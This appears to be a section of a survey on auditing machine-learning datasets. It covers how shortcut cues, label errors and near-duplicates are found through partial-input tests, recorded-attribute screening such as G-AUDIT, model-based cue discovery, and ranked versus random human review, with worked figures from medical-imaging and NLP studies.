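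An audit that tests only part of the input can also miss a cue because the auditor kept the wrong part. In fact-checking datasets, a model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Earlier audits mostly tested the claim alone. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, looked at how dataset builders create the "insufficient" cases. As a deliberately extreme example, they trained a model on data in which a fixed placeholder replaced the missing evidence. The model recognised new placeholders perfectly but failed on all 54 test cases in which human annotators had confirmed that real, related evidence was insufficient. This cue is in the evidence, so a claim-only test would miss it, but an evidence-only test would find it immediately.

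Dataset creators still treat a low score as evidence that a dataset is free of such cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces inference problems about Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only scores between 21% and 29% on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses. Because random guessing would give 33.3%, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. However, if the score is an average over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" gets about 17%. "Neutral" is a sensible answer without the premise, so a score below chance may reflect a tendency to choose it more than an absence of cues. The scores also come from general-purpose language models, and the Zoox questions looked much safer with such models than they did after training.

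Repairs based on a partial-input test miss the same cues that the test misses. The creators of SWAG, a set of sentence-completion problems, chose wrong answers that fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. According to Feng and colleagues, a stronger model that saw the full input then solved the dataset easily. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) leaves the data unchanged and uses a hypothesis-only model during training to discourage the main model from relying on the same cues. This can help only with cues in the hypothesis. Deleting the easy examples can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign that a pair is not a contradiction.

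## Screening recorded attributes and trained models for shortcuts

A partial-input test works only if the auditor can separate the part of an example that should reveal the label from the part that should not. This is hard with X-rays, because a difference between scanners can affect every pixel, including those that show the disease. Auditors can instead compare the labels with other information in the files, such as the hospital department, or study what a trained model responds to. Researchers discovered several well-known shortcuts only after a model had learned them.

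### Shortcuts that trained models exposed

For example, in the published version of their study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) also trained a network to recognise where a film came from. It named the right hospital system for more than 99.9% of the test films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It also separated Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency films with no errors in 6,254 attempts.

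The reason was easy to see. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films in inverted colours, with air white instead of black. The researchers write that these features "only became apparent to us after manual image review". Yet the team had already sorted 490 Mount Sinai films by hand into front and side views. If those were a random draw, roughly two dozen would have been emergency films. The sorters either didn't notice the inverted colours or didn't think they mattered, since their job was to check the angle of the view.

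Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the department is a confound, but a weak one. Only 7% of these films came from the emergency department, and ranking all the films by department alone would give an AUC of about 0.51. A model can therefore detect a cue perfectly and gain almost nothing from it.

The hospital system was a much more useful cue, and the team could see its effect without any films from Indiana. The network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled test films, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films and 0.733 on the NIH's. Knowing the hospital cannot help rank patients within one hospital, so much of the pooled score probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Anyone who has recorded where each film came from can run this check.

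Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested whether models given only a hip X-ray could predict 19 recorded variables. They used 23,602 X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 3% showed a fracture. The models predicted all 19 variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for which model of scanner was used, 0.79 for whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture.

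The researchers built new test sets to find out whether the fracture model relied on such variables. Each set contained the same 207 test films with fractures and about as many without, and the researchers made the two groups more alike in each successive set.

| How the team chose the films without fractures | AUC for fractures |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
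| Also similar in scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing. An auditor who had matched only age and sex would have found nothing wrong. Reading the films would not have helped either, because a film does not show how urgently the doctor ordered it.

The Mount Sinai model was weak, though. It reduced each film to ten numbers using a network trained on everyday photographs, and the model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. Badgeley and colleagues also tested a stronger fracture detector from Adelaide, which kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching. That test was less demanding because Adelaide's records contained fewer variables to match. Still, the collapse at Mount Sinai is better evidence about one model and its data than about fracture detection in general.

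Matching only works if someone has recorded the cue. When nobody has, researchers can look for it in the model's behaviour, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They rebuilt the kind of detector that many teams published early in the pandemic. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from scientific papers and websites, and the X-rays of uninfected people came from the NIH. The detector did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

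The detector's heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then trained generative networks to make uninfected films look infected and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, as they should, but also added and removed markers and altered the edges of the films.

Heat maps alone are weak evidence, because in Adebayo and colleagues' tests they often highlighted a tag the classifier did not use. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected film. The detector's output shifted towards the group the new marker came from, and it shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the film also raised the predicted odds of infection.

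All the infected patients came from one source and all the uninfected people from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. Nobody needed to open a film to see this problem, though anyone who did could see a marker or an arrow, and a person who sorted the films by label could have noticed that their style differed. DeGrave and colleagues expected less trouble from a second dataset, in which both groups came from the same region of Spain. But the two groups again came from separate collections, and a detector trained on this dataset also did badly on outside films.

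They add that even a test on films from an outside dataset can miss a shortcut. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or back to front. If either attribute is related to infection in both datasets, a model that uses it will score well on both.

Checking heat maps one at a time is slow. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, grouped similar heat maps so that a person could review a model's recurring strategies instead. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around it. One shortcut came from PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection in which some horse photographs carried a text tag naming their source. A classifier had learned to treat the tag as a sign of a horse. A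 person can read the tag on a single photograph, but would need to look at other kinds of photograph as well to realise that it goes with horses.

### Contrast and sharpness

Developers can crop out tags and markers, but every X-ray has some contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and the image-processing software. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect these two properties. They divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two random halves and altered the contrast of one half. Only contrast distinguished the halves, so a network that learned to tell them apart had to use it. The researchers trained a second kind of network on sharpness in the same way.

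Both kinds then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 films from Henry Ford Health, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and months. The networks were expected to be unable to separate the two groups on the original films, and their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. They were expected to separate the groups perfectly on films with a planted difference in contrast or sharpness, and they did.

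Zhang and colleagues next applied the networks to other collections. They also trained an ordinary COVID-19 detector on COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, and tested it on three collections that medical professionals had curated.

| Collection | AUC from sharpness | AUC from contrast | AUC of the detector trained on COVIDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
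| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| MIDRC (several US institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Real and synthetic X-rays | 0.37 | 0.05 | not tested |

In COVIDx, contrast or sharpness alone can identify infected patients fairly well. The detector trained on COVIDx was perfect on its own test films but poor on films from everywhere else. A detector trained on the Henry Ford films scored 0.78 on its own test films and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the three outside collections. COVIDx probably has other shortcuts too, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop.

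The last row compares real X-rays with synthetic ones from a generative model. Contrast separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.05. That is as informative as 0.95, because the choice of which group counts as positive is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the synthetic films as visually realistic. A radiologist can see that one film is sharper than another, but films vary so much that the difference is not suspicious unless the reader compares many films grouped by label.

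Somebody still has to interpret the scores. The researchers' rule is that an AUC significantly different from 0.5 indicates a shortcut. The sharpness score for MIDRC, 0.45, is significantly different, but they describe that collection as free of shortcuts. This is reasonable, since the same kind of network had an AUC just as far from 0.5 on the Henry Ford films, but it means they relied on their own judgement as well as the rule.

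### How G-AUDIT scores an attribute

Zhang and colleagues had to suspect contrast before they could train a network to find it. G-AUDIT, the auditing method from Drenkow and colleagues, instead ranks every attribute that a dataset records, from a patient's age to an image's height in pixels. It scores each attribute on utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can work out the attribute from the example itself. An attribute needs both to be a shortcut, because a model usually receives only the image or text, not the accompanying record.

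Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits. It is 1 when two labels are equally common and 0 when every example has the same label. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the example with two hospitals, 21% of all films show pneumonia, which gives an uncertainty of 0.74 bits. The rate is 40% among the first hospital's films and 2% among the second's, so knowing the hospital reduces the average uncertainty by a quarter, to 0.56 bits. Drenkow and colleagues rescale the result to correct for chance and for the number of categories. Computing utility requires no trained model.

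To estimate detectability, the auditor trains models to predict the attribute from the examples. The auditor splits the dataset into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the attribute in the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every example a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and recorded attributes, rescaled in the same way.

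A model might guess the attribute indirectly, by recognising the label. In the two-hospital example, 400 of the 420 films with pneumonia came from the first hospital. A model that recognised only pneumonia could therefore often identify the hospital correctly, even if the hospitals' films were otherwise identical. To prevent this, G-AUDIT trains a separate model for each label, so that each model compares only films with the same diagnosis.

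Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) tested this precaution in *Data AUDIT*, which introduced an earlier version of the method. They invented an attribute that changed nothing in the images and assigned it more often to malignant skin lesions than to benign ones. Networks could still predict it better than chance, but its detectability was indistinguishable from zero once the researchers took the diagnosis into account.

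The precaution backfires when the label depends on the data instead of the other way round. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of using disease and injuries to predict death. The two are unrelated among patients in general, but among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease. A model trained only on deaths would therefore find a link that does not exist in the whole population. For such tasks, the auditor uses one model for all labels. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which case applies.

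The scores have no natural scale, and Drenkow and colleagues warn against comparing them across datasets or applying a fixed threshold. They describe an optional calibration that relates utility to possible harm. The auditor adds an artificial cue that a model will reliably detect, such as a watermark, to the training images. The watermark initially matches the label in every image, and the auditor then reverses it in a growing share of images to weaken the link. At each strength of the link, the auditor trains a model and tests it twice, once with the same link as in training and once with the watermark always on the wrong images. The difference between the two AUCs approximates the most harm that a cue of that utility could do.

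### Skin lesions, medical notes and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
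| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes have nothing to do with the disease and are probably correlated with the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized every photograph to the same dimensions before the audit, so the original height must have left some trace in the picture or been correlated with something that did. Toufah and colleagues found the same with resized mammograms. Skin colour is fairly detectable but unrelated to the label in this collection, so a model would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut. The model could still do worse on darker skin for other reasons, such as having seen few examples.

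A utility of 0.05 is a modest association. If half of the lesions were malignant, a two-valued attribute would reach it by matching the label in about 63% of the photographs. According to the calibration, a cue of that strength could still lower a model's AUC by about 0.2. That drop comes from a test where the cue is always wrong, which would hardly ever happen in a real clinic. The cue is more likely to be uninformative, as when a third hospital stamps none of its films.

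The second dataset has 5,201 passages from medical notes, labelled for language that may stigmatise patients. For example, the word "claims" can cast doubt on a patient who says they brush their teeth twice a day, but not when it refers to insurance. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. This fits an earlier study of the same notes, in which trained models seemed to encode race and sex only as far as the specialty explained them. But a model that learns the specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because all the obstetric patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

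The third dataset has 34,386 intensive care records, with 40 features for predicting death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. This is unsurprising because the file marks a missing temperature with a negative number, which the model receives directly. Detectability correlated well with how easily the researchers could recover each attribute from a trained model, with rank correlations from 0.75 to 0.92 depending on the type of model.

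Drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable. A clinician might accept them as a sign of how ill the patient is, or object that the model is copying the doctors' judgement. G-AUDIT cannot determine which view is right, and its developers write that experts still have to decide which high-scoring attributes are flaws.

### Would G-AUDIT have found the shortcuts that people found?

Drenkow and colleagues point out that researchers found, by manual inspection, both watermarks on X-rays and chest drains in films of collapsed lungs. They say that G-AUDIT "would automatically and more efficiently enable detection" of such cues before training. They did not test G-AUDIT on either case or compare it with human readers.

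The claim is wrong for the chest drains unless somebody labels the drains first, because both scores require a recorded value for the attribute. G-AUDIT could have used the labels that a radiologist added to a test set to measure how strongly drains are associated with the diagnosis and how detectable they are. But the radiologist added those labels only after Oakden-Rayner had noticed the problem.

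The watermarks are a more favourable case because DeGrave and colleagues knew which collection each film came from. An audit of that attribute would have found the highest possible utility. The detectability score would have been useless, though, because all films with the same diagnosis came from the same source, so a separate model for each label would have had no sources to tell apart. An auditor would have had to act on utility alone, which in this case means reading a list of sources. Pavlak and colleagues had already observed a milder form of this problem, in which detectability fell as utility rose.

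They also ran the earlier version on natural attributes of HAM10000, another collection of skin lesions. It ranked the source of the data as the biggest concern, followed by skin colour, then rulers in the photograph and ink marks on the skin. They believe nobody had documented the concern about source before. The source was already recorded, so this is a success for screening. Rulers and ink marks, like chest drains, can be screened only after somebody records which images contain them.

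When an attribute is recorded, the method can outperform a person. Pavlak and colleagues planted cues in 36 combinations of type and strength and detected 32 of them. The four they missed all involved light file compression, which did not measurably harm the models. They also detected random noise too faint for people to see. This kind of audit uses every example in the dataset, while a person inspecting a sample sees only part of it.

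Many public datasets record few attributes, however. Badgeley and colleagues noted in 2019 that the largest public radiology collections left out the scanner settings and hospital variables that had mattered in their study. Missing attributes can also limit newer audits. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* locates cues that people cannot see by comparing a model's heat maps with those of a model trained to predict an attribute such as sex, so the dataset must record that attribute.

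### Letting a network propose the cues

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, looked for shortcuts in ImageNet without a list of attributes. They used a network trained to classify the images despite small, deliberate changes to their pixels, which makes it easier for people to see what the network responds to. Just before its output, the network computes numbers called features, each of which tends to respond to some visual pattern. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers selected the five features that contributed most to the network's decision, giving 5,000 class-feature pairs.

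Five crowd workers then judged what each feature was responding to. They saw the five images in the class that activated the feature most, with heat maps and altered versions that exaggerated the pattern. Each worker decided whether the focus was the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the researchers counted the feature as spurious for that class. They found 630 spurious pairs of class and feature across 357 classes, including water behind otters. The network's activations determined which images workers saw, at most 25 of the roughly 1,300 training images in a class.

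Some of these judgements were close. For one feature of the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, three workers thought the focus was the mountain behind the animal and two thought it was the animal, so the researchers counted the feature as spurious. Whether a pattern is spurious also depends on the class, since flowers define a daisy but are only a common background for a monarch butterfly.

Wang and colleagues checked the results with a second study, in which workers compared heat maps from more images. The workers confirmed for 95.3% of the pairs that the feature kept responding to the same thing. This supports the heat maps, but the study did not test whether the first group was right to call a feature spurious.

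The researchers also checked whether the cues affected models. They ranked the images in each class by how strongly they activated the spurious features, then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test images. All 89 models were less accurate when the cues were absent, by 10 to 30 percentage points. The same classes tended to lose accuracy in different models, with an average correlation of 0.69, so the data probably matter more than the model's design. In about 16% of the classes, though, the models did worse when the cue was present. They often failed on photographs of car wheels that showed the rest of the car, perhaps because "car" was also a reasonable answer.

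The method can find cues that nobody had listed. In a set of celebrity portraits that researchers use to study how models confuse hair colour with gender, it also found that a model could associate brown skin with brown hair. But it considers only five features per class and depends on a single network, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not find every shortcut. They also argue that patterns that mean nothing to people should be ignored, so the method would probably miss the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues planted in ImageNet.

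They estimate that a person needs 30 to 40 seconds per class and consider this human involvement a strength, because people choose which cues a model should ignore. They suggest automating the choice by having another model outline the object and flagging any feature that responds mainly to pixels outside it. This would flag a feature that responds to the mountain behind the ibex, but not one that responds to a cue printed on the object itself.

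### Letting a language model propose the cues

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ran a similar search on text without human judges. They gave a language model small batches of training examples without their labels and asked for surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. The model wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, so a computer could check it on the whole dataset. For inference data, one pattern might be a negation in the second sentence.

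The system merges duplicates, has a second language model check that each line of code matches its description, and tests whether each pattern is associated with a label. An association counts only if it appears in two separate parts of the data. In MultiNLI, the inference dataset described earlier, ten patterns passed these checks. They included negation as a sign of contradiction and several kinds of word overlap between the two sentences as signs of entailment.

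The next step tests whether a trained classifier uses the patterns. A language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and the system measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a stronger successor, relied on six.

When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of contradiction were about ten times higher. This was one of the strongest associations, but neither model relied on it. A list of statistical associations, such as the skewed words in SNLI, can therefore include cues that a given model does not use.

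Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on two collections of film reviews labelled by sentiment, where they expected to find no shortcuts. The statistical step found many words that predict the label, but the classifier relied on none of the 13 that had enough examples to test. It may still use words like "wonderful", because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, and a review without "wonderful" would still have been positive. The test therefore distinguishes between the wording and the meaning it conveys, which Eisenstein had argued a statistical test alone cannot do.

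The evidence that the edits were sound is fairly good. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. Retraining with the discovered patterns also raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on HANS, a test set designed to detect models that rely on word overlap.

In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked, without using those annotations. A list of the ten single words most associated with the labels contained only insults. The richer patterns gave better results than the word list with one retraining method and worse results with another.

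Rediscovering known shortcuts is limited evidence that a method can find unknown ones. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which cues those models use. The training data of the language model that proposed the patterns probably included discussions of negation and word overlap in inference data. A fairer test would use a new dataset with planted cues that no published paper describes.

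The method also finds only patterns that a line of code can express. It would miss a difference in topic or style, which a person might notice after reading fifty examples. When two patterns occur together, the system usually removes both at once, so the measured effect can overstate the effect of either one alone.

People still have to decide what counts as a fault. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery steps on RewardBench2, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. In its safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they occurred. If the prompts are dangerous, refusing may be the right answer, and a model that learned to prefer refusals would be working as intended. Someone would have to read the prompts to check whether they are dangerous.

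## Random review against machine-ranked review: label errors, duplicates and contamination

People can read only a small part of a large dataset, either a random sample or the top of a machine-ranked list. Researchers have compared the two for wrong labels and copied examples by giving reviewers both kinds of sample and counting the faults.

### How an algorithm orders the examples

To look for label errors, many algorithms train a model on the dataset and compare its predictions with the recorded labels. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, give an example with one recorded label a score in two parts:

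score = −ln(p) − H.

Here p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, and H is the model's uncertainty over all possible labels. If the model gives a chest X-ray labelled "healthy" a 5% probability of being healthy, the first term is 3.0 and H is 0.2, so the score is 2.8. If the model is evenly split between "healthy" and "pneumonia", the score is 0, and if it gives "healthy" 95%, the score is −0.15. Reviewers therefore start with films where the model clearly contradicts the label, then check the doubtful ones, and finish with those where the model and label agree. The score subtracts uncertainty because a doubtful film may need several opinions before a majority forms, and the same effort would correct more labels elsewhere.

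Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, take a different approach with a tool called SelfClean. It first trains a network on the images alone, by teaching it to give matching outputs for altered versions of the same image. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar images end up close together. For each image, SelfClean finds the distance to the nearest image with the same label (d_same) and to the nearest image with a different label (d_other), and computes

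s = d_other² / (d_same² + d_other²).

A low score is suspicious. If a photograph labelled "psoriasis" is 0.1 away from a photograph of eczema and 0.4 away from the nearest other photograph labelled "psoriasis", its score is 0.06. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 0.94.

Finding near-duplicates doesn't require labels. SelfClean measures the distance between every pair of images and lists the closest first. It also ranks off-topic images, such as a picture of laboratory equipment among photographs of skin. To find them, it merges neighbouring images into larger and larger clusters and picks out the images that join last.

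### Fifty ranked images and fifty random ones

To test the rankings, Gröger and colleagues showed reviewers the 50 top-ranked items and 50 random ones for each kind of fault in four datasets. Medical experts judged two collections of skin photographs, DDI and Fitzpatrick17k. Crowd workers judged ImageNet and Food-101N, a collection of food photographs. The reviewers could not see the rankings, and a majority vote decided each case.

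| Dataset | Wrong labels: top 50 | Wrong labels: random 50 | Near-duplicates: top 50 | Near-duplicates: random 50 | Off-topic: top 50 | Off-topic: random 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDI | 22% | 32% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 54% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 14% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 36% | 0% | 92% | 0% | 62% | 48% |
| Food-101N | 72% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 24% | 4% |

The ranked samples contained significantly more faults in nine of the 12 comparisons. The exceptions were wrong labels in DDI and off-topic images in DDI and ImageNet.

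In DDI, reviewers rejected 11 of the top 50 labels and 16 of the random 50. Chance could easily produce this gap, so the ranking probably made no difference. The verdicts are also doubtful. For *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023), three dermatology experts reviewed a SelfClean ranking of the same 656 photographs, and the study estimated that only about 1% of the labels were wrong. It counted an error only if all three experts agreed, which explains some of the difference from the 32% rejected in the random sample. But estimates this far apart also suggest that experts often can't tell from a photograph alone whether a diagnosis is wrong.

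The ImageNet figures for off-topic images have a similar problem. Crowd workers called 48% of the random images irrelevant, while SelfClean's automatic mode, which works without human review, flagged none of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as off-topic. The workers probably understood "irrelevant" differently from the researchers.

Ranking has its largest advantage in finding near-duplicates, but random pairs are a weak comparison because they are so rarely duplicates. The 16,577 photographs in Fitzpatrick17k make about 137 million pairs. Even if 10,000 of those were duplicates, only about one random pair in 14,000 would be. Reviewing single images at random is hardly better. If the collection had 3,000 duplicate pairs, someone who looked at 300 random photographs would, on average, see both photographs from only one pair, and would still have to notice the resemblance.

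Checking every pair is also impractical. DDI is tiny, but its photographs make 214,840 pairs. The crowd workers earned three cents per judgement, or roughly $9 an hour, which implies about 12 seconds for each. At that pace, one person would need more than 700 hours to compare all the pairs in DDI. People therefore need an algorithm to propose candidate near-duplicates. They can confirm the candidates easily, and the dermatology study found some evidence that this takes no medical training.

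### A larger test on the same photographs

Samples of 50 are small, and researchers often evaluate a cleaning tool on faults that another tool helped to find. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) largely avoided these problems by having people check all of Fitzpatrick17k. They collected 496,377 yes-or-no judgements from 933 crowd workers with medical knowledge, and used a statistical model to give more weight to the more reliable workers. At three cents each, the judgements would cost about $15,000.

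The workers judged whether each photograph belonged in the collection and whether its diagnosis was clearly wrong. For duplicates, they compared each photograph with its nearest neighbour according to a network's representations. The researchers repeated this step for the confirmed duplicates until no new ones appeared. This method takes at most two comparisons per photograph, instead of 137 million in total. However, it assumes that a photograph's duplicates are all closer to it than any other photograph is.

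The workers found 613 off-topic images (4% of the collection), 3,556 near-duplicates (21%) and 5,346 clearly wrong labels (32%). The researchers then measured how well algorithms would have ranked these faults.

The 1,000 pairs that SelfClean ranked as most likely to be near-duplicates were all real duplicates, and its AUC was 0.92. Two older methods, which compare pixels or compact fingerprints of the images, did about as well as guessing. The test favours SelfClean somewhat, because a similar network had chosen the pairs that people judged. To check how much this mattered, the researchers had people judge 450 more pairs that other methods rated as similar. Only 17 were duplicates, and SelfClean's AUC hardly changed.

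Ranking also helped find off-topic images. SelfClean's top 100 contained 52 of them, compared with about four in a random 100. General-purpose outlier detectors had fewer in their top 100 but ranked the whole collection better, with AUCs of about 0.76 against SelfClean's 0.67. A team that can check only 100 images would do better with SelfClean, but one planning to check thousands might prefer an outlier detector.

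No method was much use for finding label errors. SelfClean had the highest AUC, 0.58, while Confident Learning, the method behind the widely used Cleanlab, scored 0.48. Of the 100 labels each method ranked as most suspect, at most 35 were wrong, compared with about 32 expected in a random 100. Artificial errors are much easier to find. When SelfClean's developers randomly changed labels in a set of X-rays sorted by body part, its AUC was 0.99. A foot labelled "skull" is obviously wrong, but a real mistake in a skin diagnosis usually confuses two conditions that look alike.

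This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, in which experts found wrong labels in 54% of SelfClean's top 50 and 12% of a random 50 from the same collection. One likely reason is that the judges differed. Crowd workers rejected 32% of all labels and SelfClean's automatic mode rejected 0.6%, compared with the experts' 12% of a random sample. When three practising dermatologists rechecked 400 of the crowd's verdicts on labels, their majority agreed with the crowd on only 67%, and they often disagreed with one another. Mistaken verdicts move every method's score closer to chance, so the rankings may be better than they look. Even so, a ranking is not a reliable way to find wrong diagnoses when specialists can't agree which diagnoses are wrong.

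### How much reviewing a ranking saves

Rankings save more time when reviewers have clear rules for what counts as an error. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) studied a large commercial programme in which workers grade how well a search result matches a query, from "perfect" to "unacceptable". Experts who helped develop the guidelines had already audited 42,611 of these grades.

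The researchers, all at Apple, trained a program to predict which grades the experts had overturned. It used the worker's past error rate and experience, the time spent on the task, and properties of the query, such as its popularity. Because the program did not have to work out the right grade itself, a team could build such a ranking even for a task that no model does well, provided it keeps records of who labelled what.

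For music searches, an auditor choosing tasks at random would have to check about 5,000 to catch 80% of the errors. With the ranking, about 3,000 would be enough, or 40% fewer. The first 100 ranked tasks were more than four times as likely to contain an error as random ones. The program was less accurate for video and app searches, with an AUC of about 0.65 compared with 0.75 for music, so ranking would reduce the number of checks by less there. All these figures come from replaying finished audits, not from a live trial.

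A ranked sample cannot show how common errors are in the whole dataset. About 10% of the grades in this programme were wrong, so someone who took the first 100 ranked tasks as typical would overestimate the error rate at least fourfold. A team could avoid this by also reviewing a random sample. With 300 grades, it could estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points. Peters and colleagues also warn that auditors may become too ready to overturn grades if they know that suspicious ones come first, so they suggest shuffling the selected tasks.

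Bernhardt and colleagues used a simulation to compare how many new labels random selection and machine ranking needed. They took 26,684 chest X-rays from ChestXray14, used radiologists' later relabelling to identify which original labels were wrong, and added some errors of their own. About 87% of the resulting labels were correct. Random selection needed three times as many new labels as machine ranking to raise this to 90%. On everyday photographs with 15% wrong labels, it needed 2.5 times as many.

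Those targets are modest, however. Reaching 90% means correcting about a fifth of the errors in the X-rays and a third of those in the photographs, and a good ranking puts the easiest errors first. Peters and colleagues found that the advantage of ranking levelled off as auditors worked down the list, so a team that wants to remove nearly all errors should expect ranking to save less effort.

How well ranking works also depends on the kind of error. In another simulation, 40% of the labels on a set of photographs were wrong, and the researchers relabelled the top-ranked 10%. Of the selected labels, 97.5% were wrong when the errors were random, and 86.8% were wrong when the errors depended on what was in the picture, as people's mistakes usually do. Both figures are far above the 40% that random selection would give.

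How much corrections help a model depends on how many faults the data had. An ordinary network trained on 5,000 photographs, 30% of them mislabelled, reached 64.1% accuracy. It reached 68.4% after Bernhardt and colleagues relabelled about a third of the photographs in ranked order, and 73.6% when all the labels were correct. The datasets in the SelfClean study had fewer detectable faults, and removing the flagged images from the training data changed most scores by less than half a percentage point.

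Reviewers also have to decide when to stop. In the dermatology study, the experts went down each ranked list until they had seen 58 clean items in a row. When they were looking for irrelevant images, this rule made the work 14 times faster on average. The rule is still reasonable if the ranking is useless, because the 58 items are then like a random sample. If 5% of the items were faulty, a sample of that size would be entirely clean only about 5% of the time, so a clean run suggests that no more than about 5% are faulty.

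Machine-ranked review fails if the ranking puts the faults last. In one test, the SelfClean researchers hid X-rays among everyday photographs. When SelfClean used a network trained on ImageNet, it placed nearly all the X-rays at the end of the list. On average, a reviewer following that list would have had to inspect almost five times as many images as with a random order. The X-rays may have resembled one another so closely that none of them looked isolated. With a network trained on the mixed dataset, the reviewer would have had to inspect only a fifth as many images as with a random order. Reviewers can guard against this failure by checking a few dozen random items from the lower part of the list before they stop.

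### Errors that the tool did not flag

In *CLEANANERCorp*, a full review changed far more labels than a tool had flagged. Al-Duwais, Al-Khalifa and Al-Salman (2024) corrected a standard Arabic dataset of about 150,000 words from news articles. Each label marks a word as part of the name of a person, place, organisation or something else, or as not part of a name. They first ran Cleanlab, which flagged 1,945 possible errors, and went through these by hand. An annotator then relabelled the whole dataset, and a final round of revision settled the ambiguous cases. In total, they changed 9,605 labels, or 6.4%.

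Even if every flag was right, the tool found at most a fifth of what the researchers eventually changed. The researchers also refined the labelling guidelines, so the tool did not necessarily miss four errors in five. For example, they decided to treat national sports teams as organisations instead of places, and to stop treating currencies as names. A tool that looks for labels inconsistent with the rest of the data has no way to identify changes that depend on new guidelines.

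Most of the changes (7,569) added a label to a word that had none. In the training set, the number of labels for miscellaneous names rose from 1,263 to 5,263. A model trained on the old data would probably have learned to leave such names unlabelled, so the tool would have had nothing to flag, as with the consistent errors in RVL-CDIP. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method.

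Cleanlab's list may still have been the best place to start. The full review covered 77 times as many words as the tool had flagged, but led to only about five times as many changes as there were flags. If most of the flags were right, which Al-Duwais and colleagues do not report, reviewers corrected far more labels per hour on flagged words than on the rest.

Models scored higher on the new version. The F1 score of AraBERT, the best-known of them, rose from 0.83 to 0.89. But the researchers had corrected the test labels as well as the training labels, so the gain could come from better training, a more consistent test, or both.

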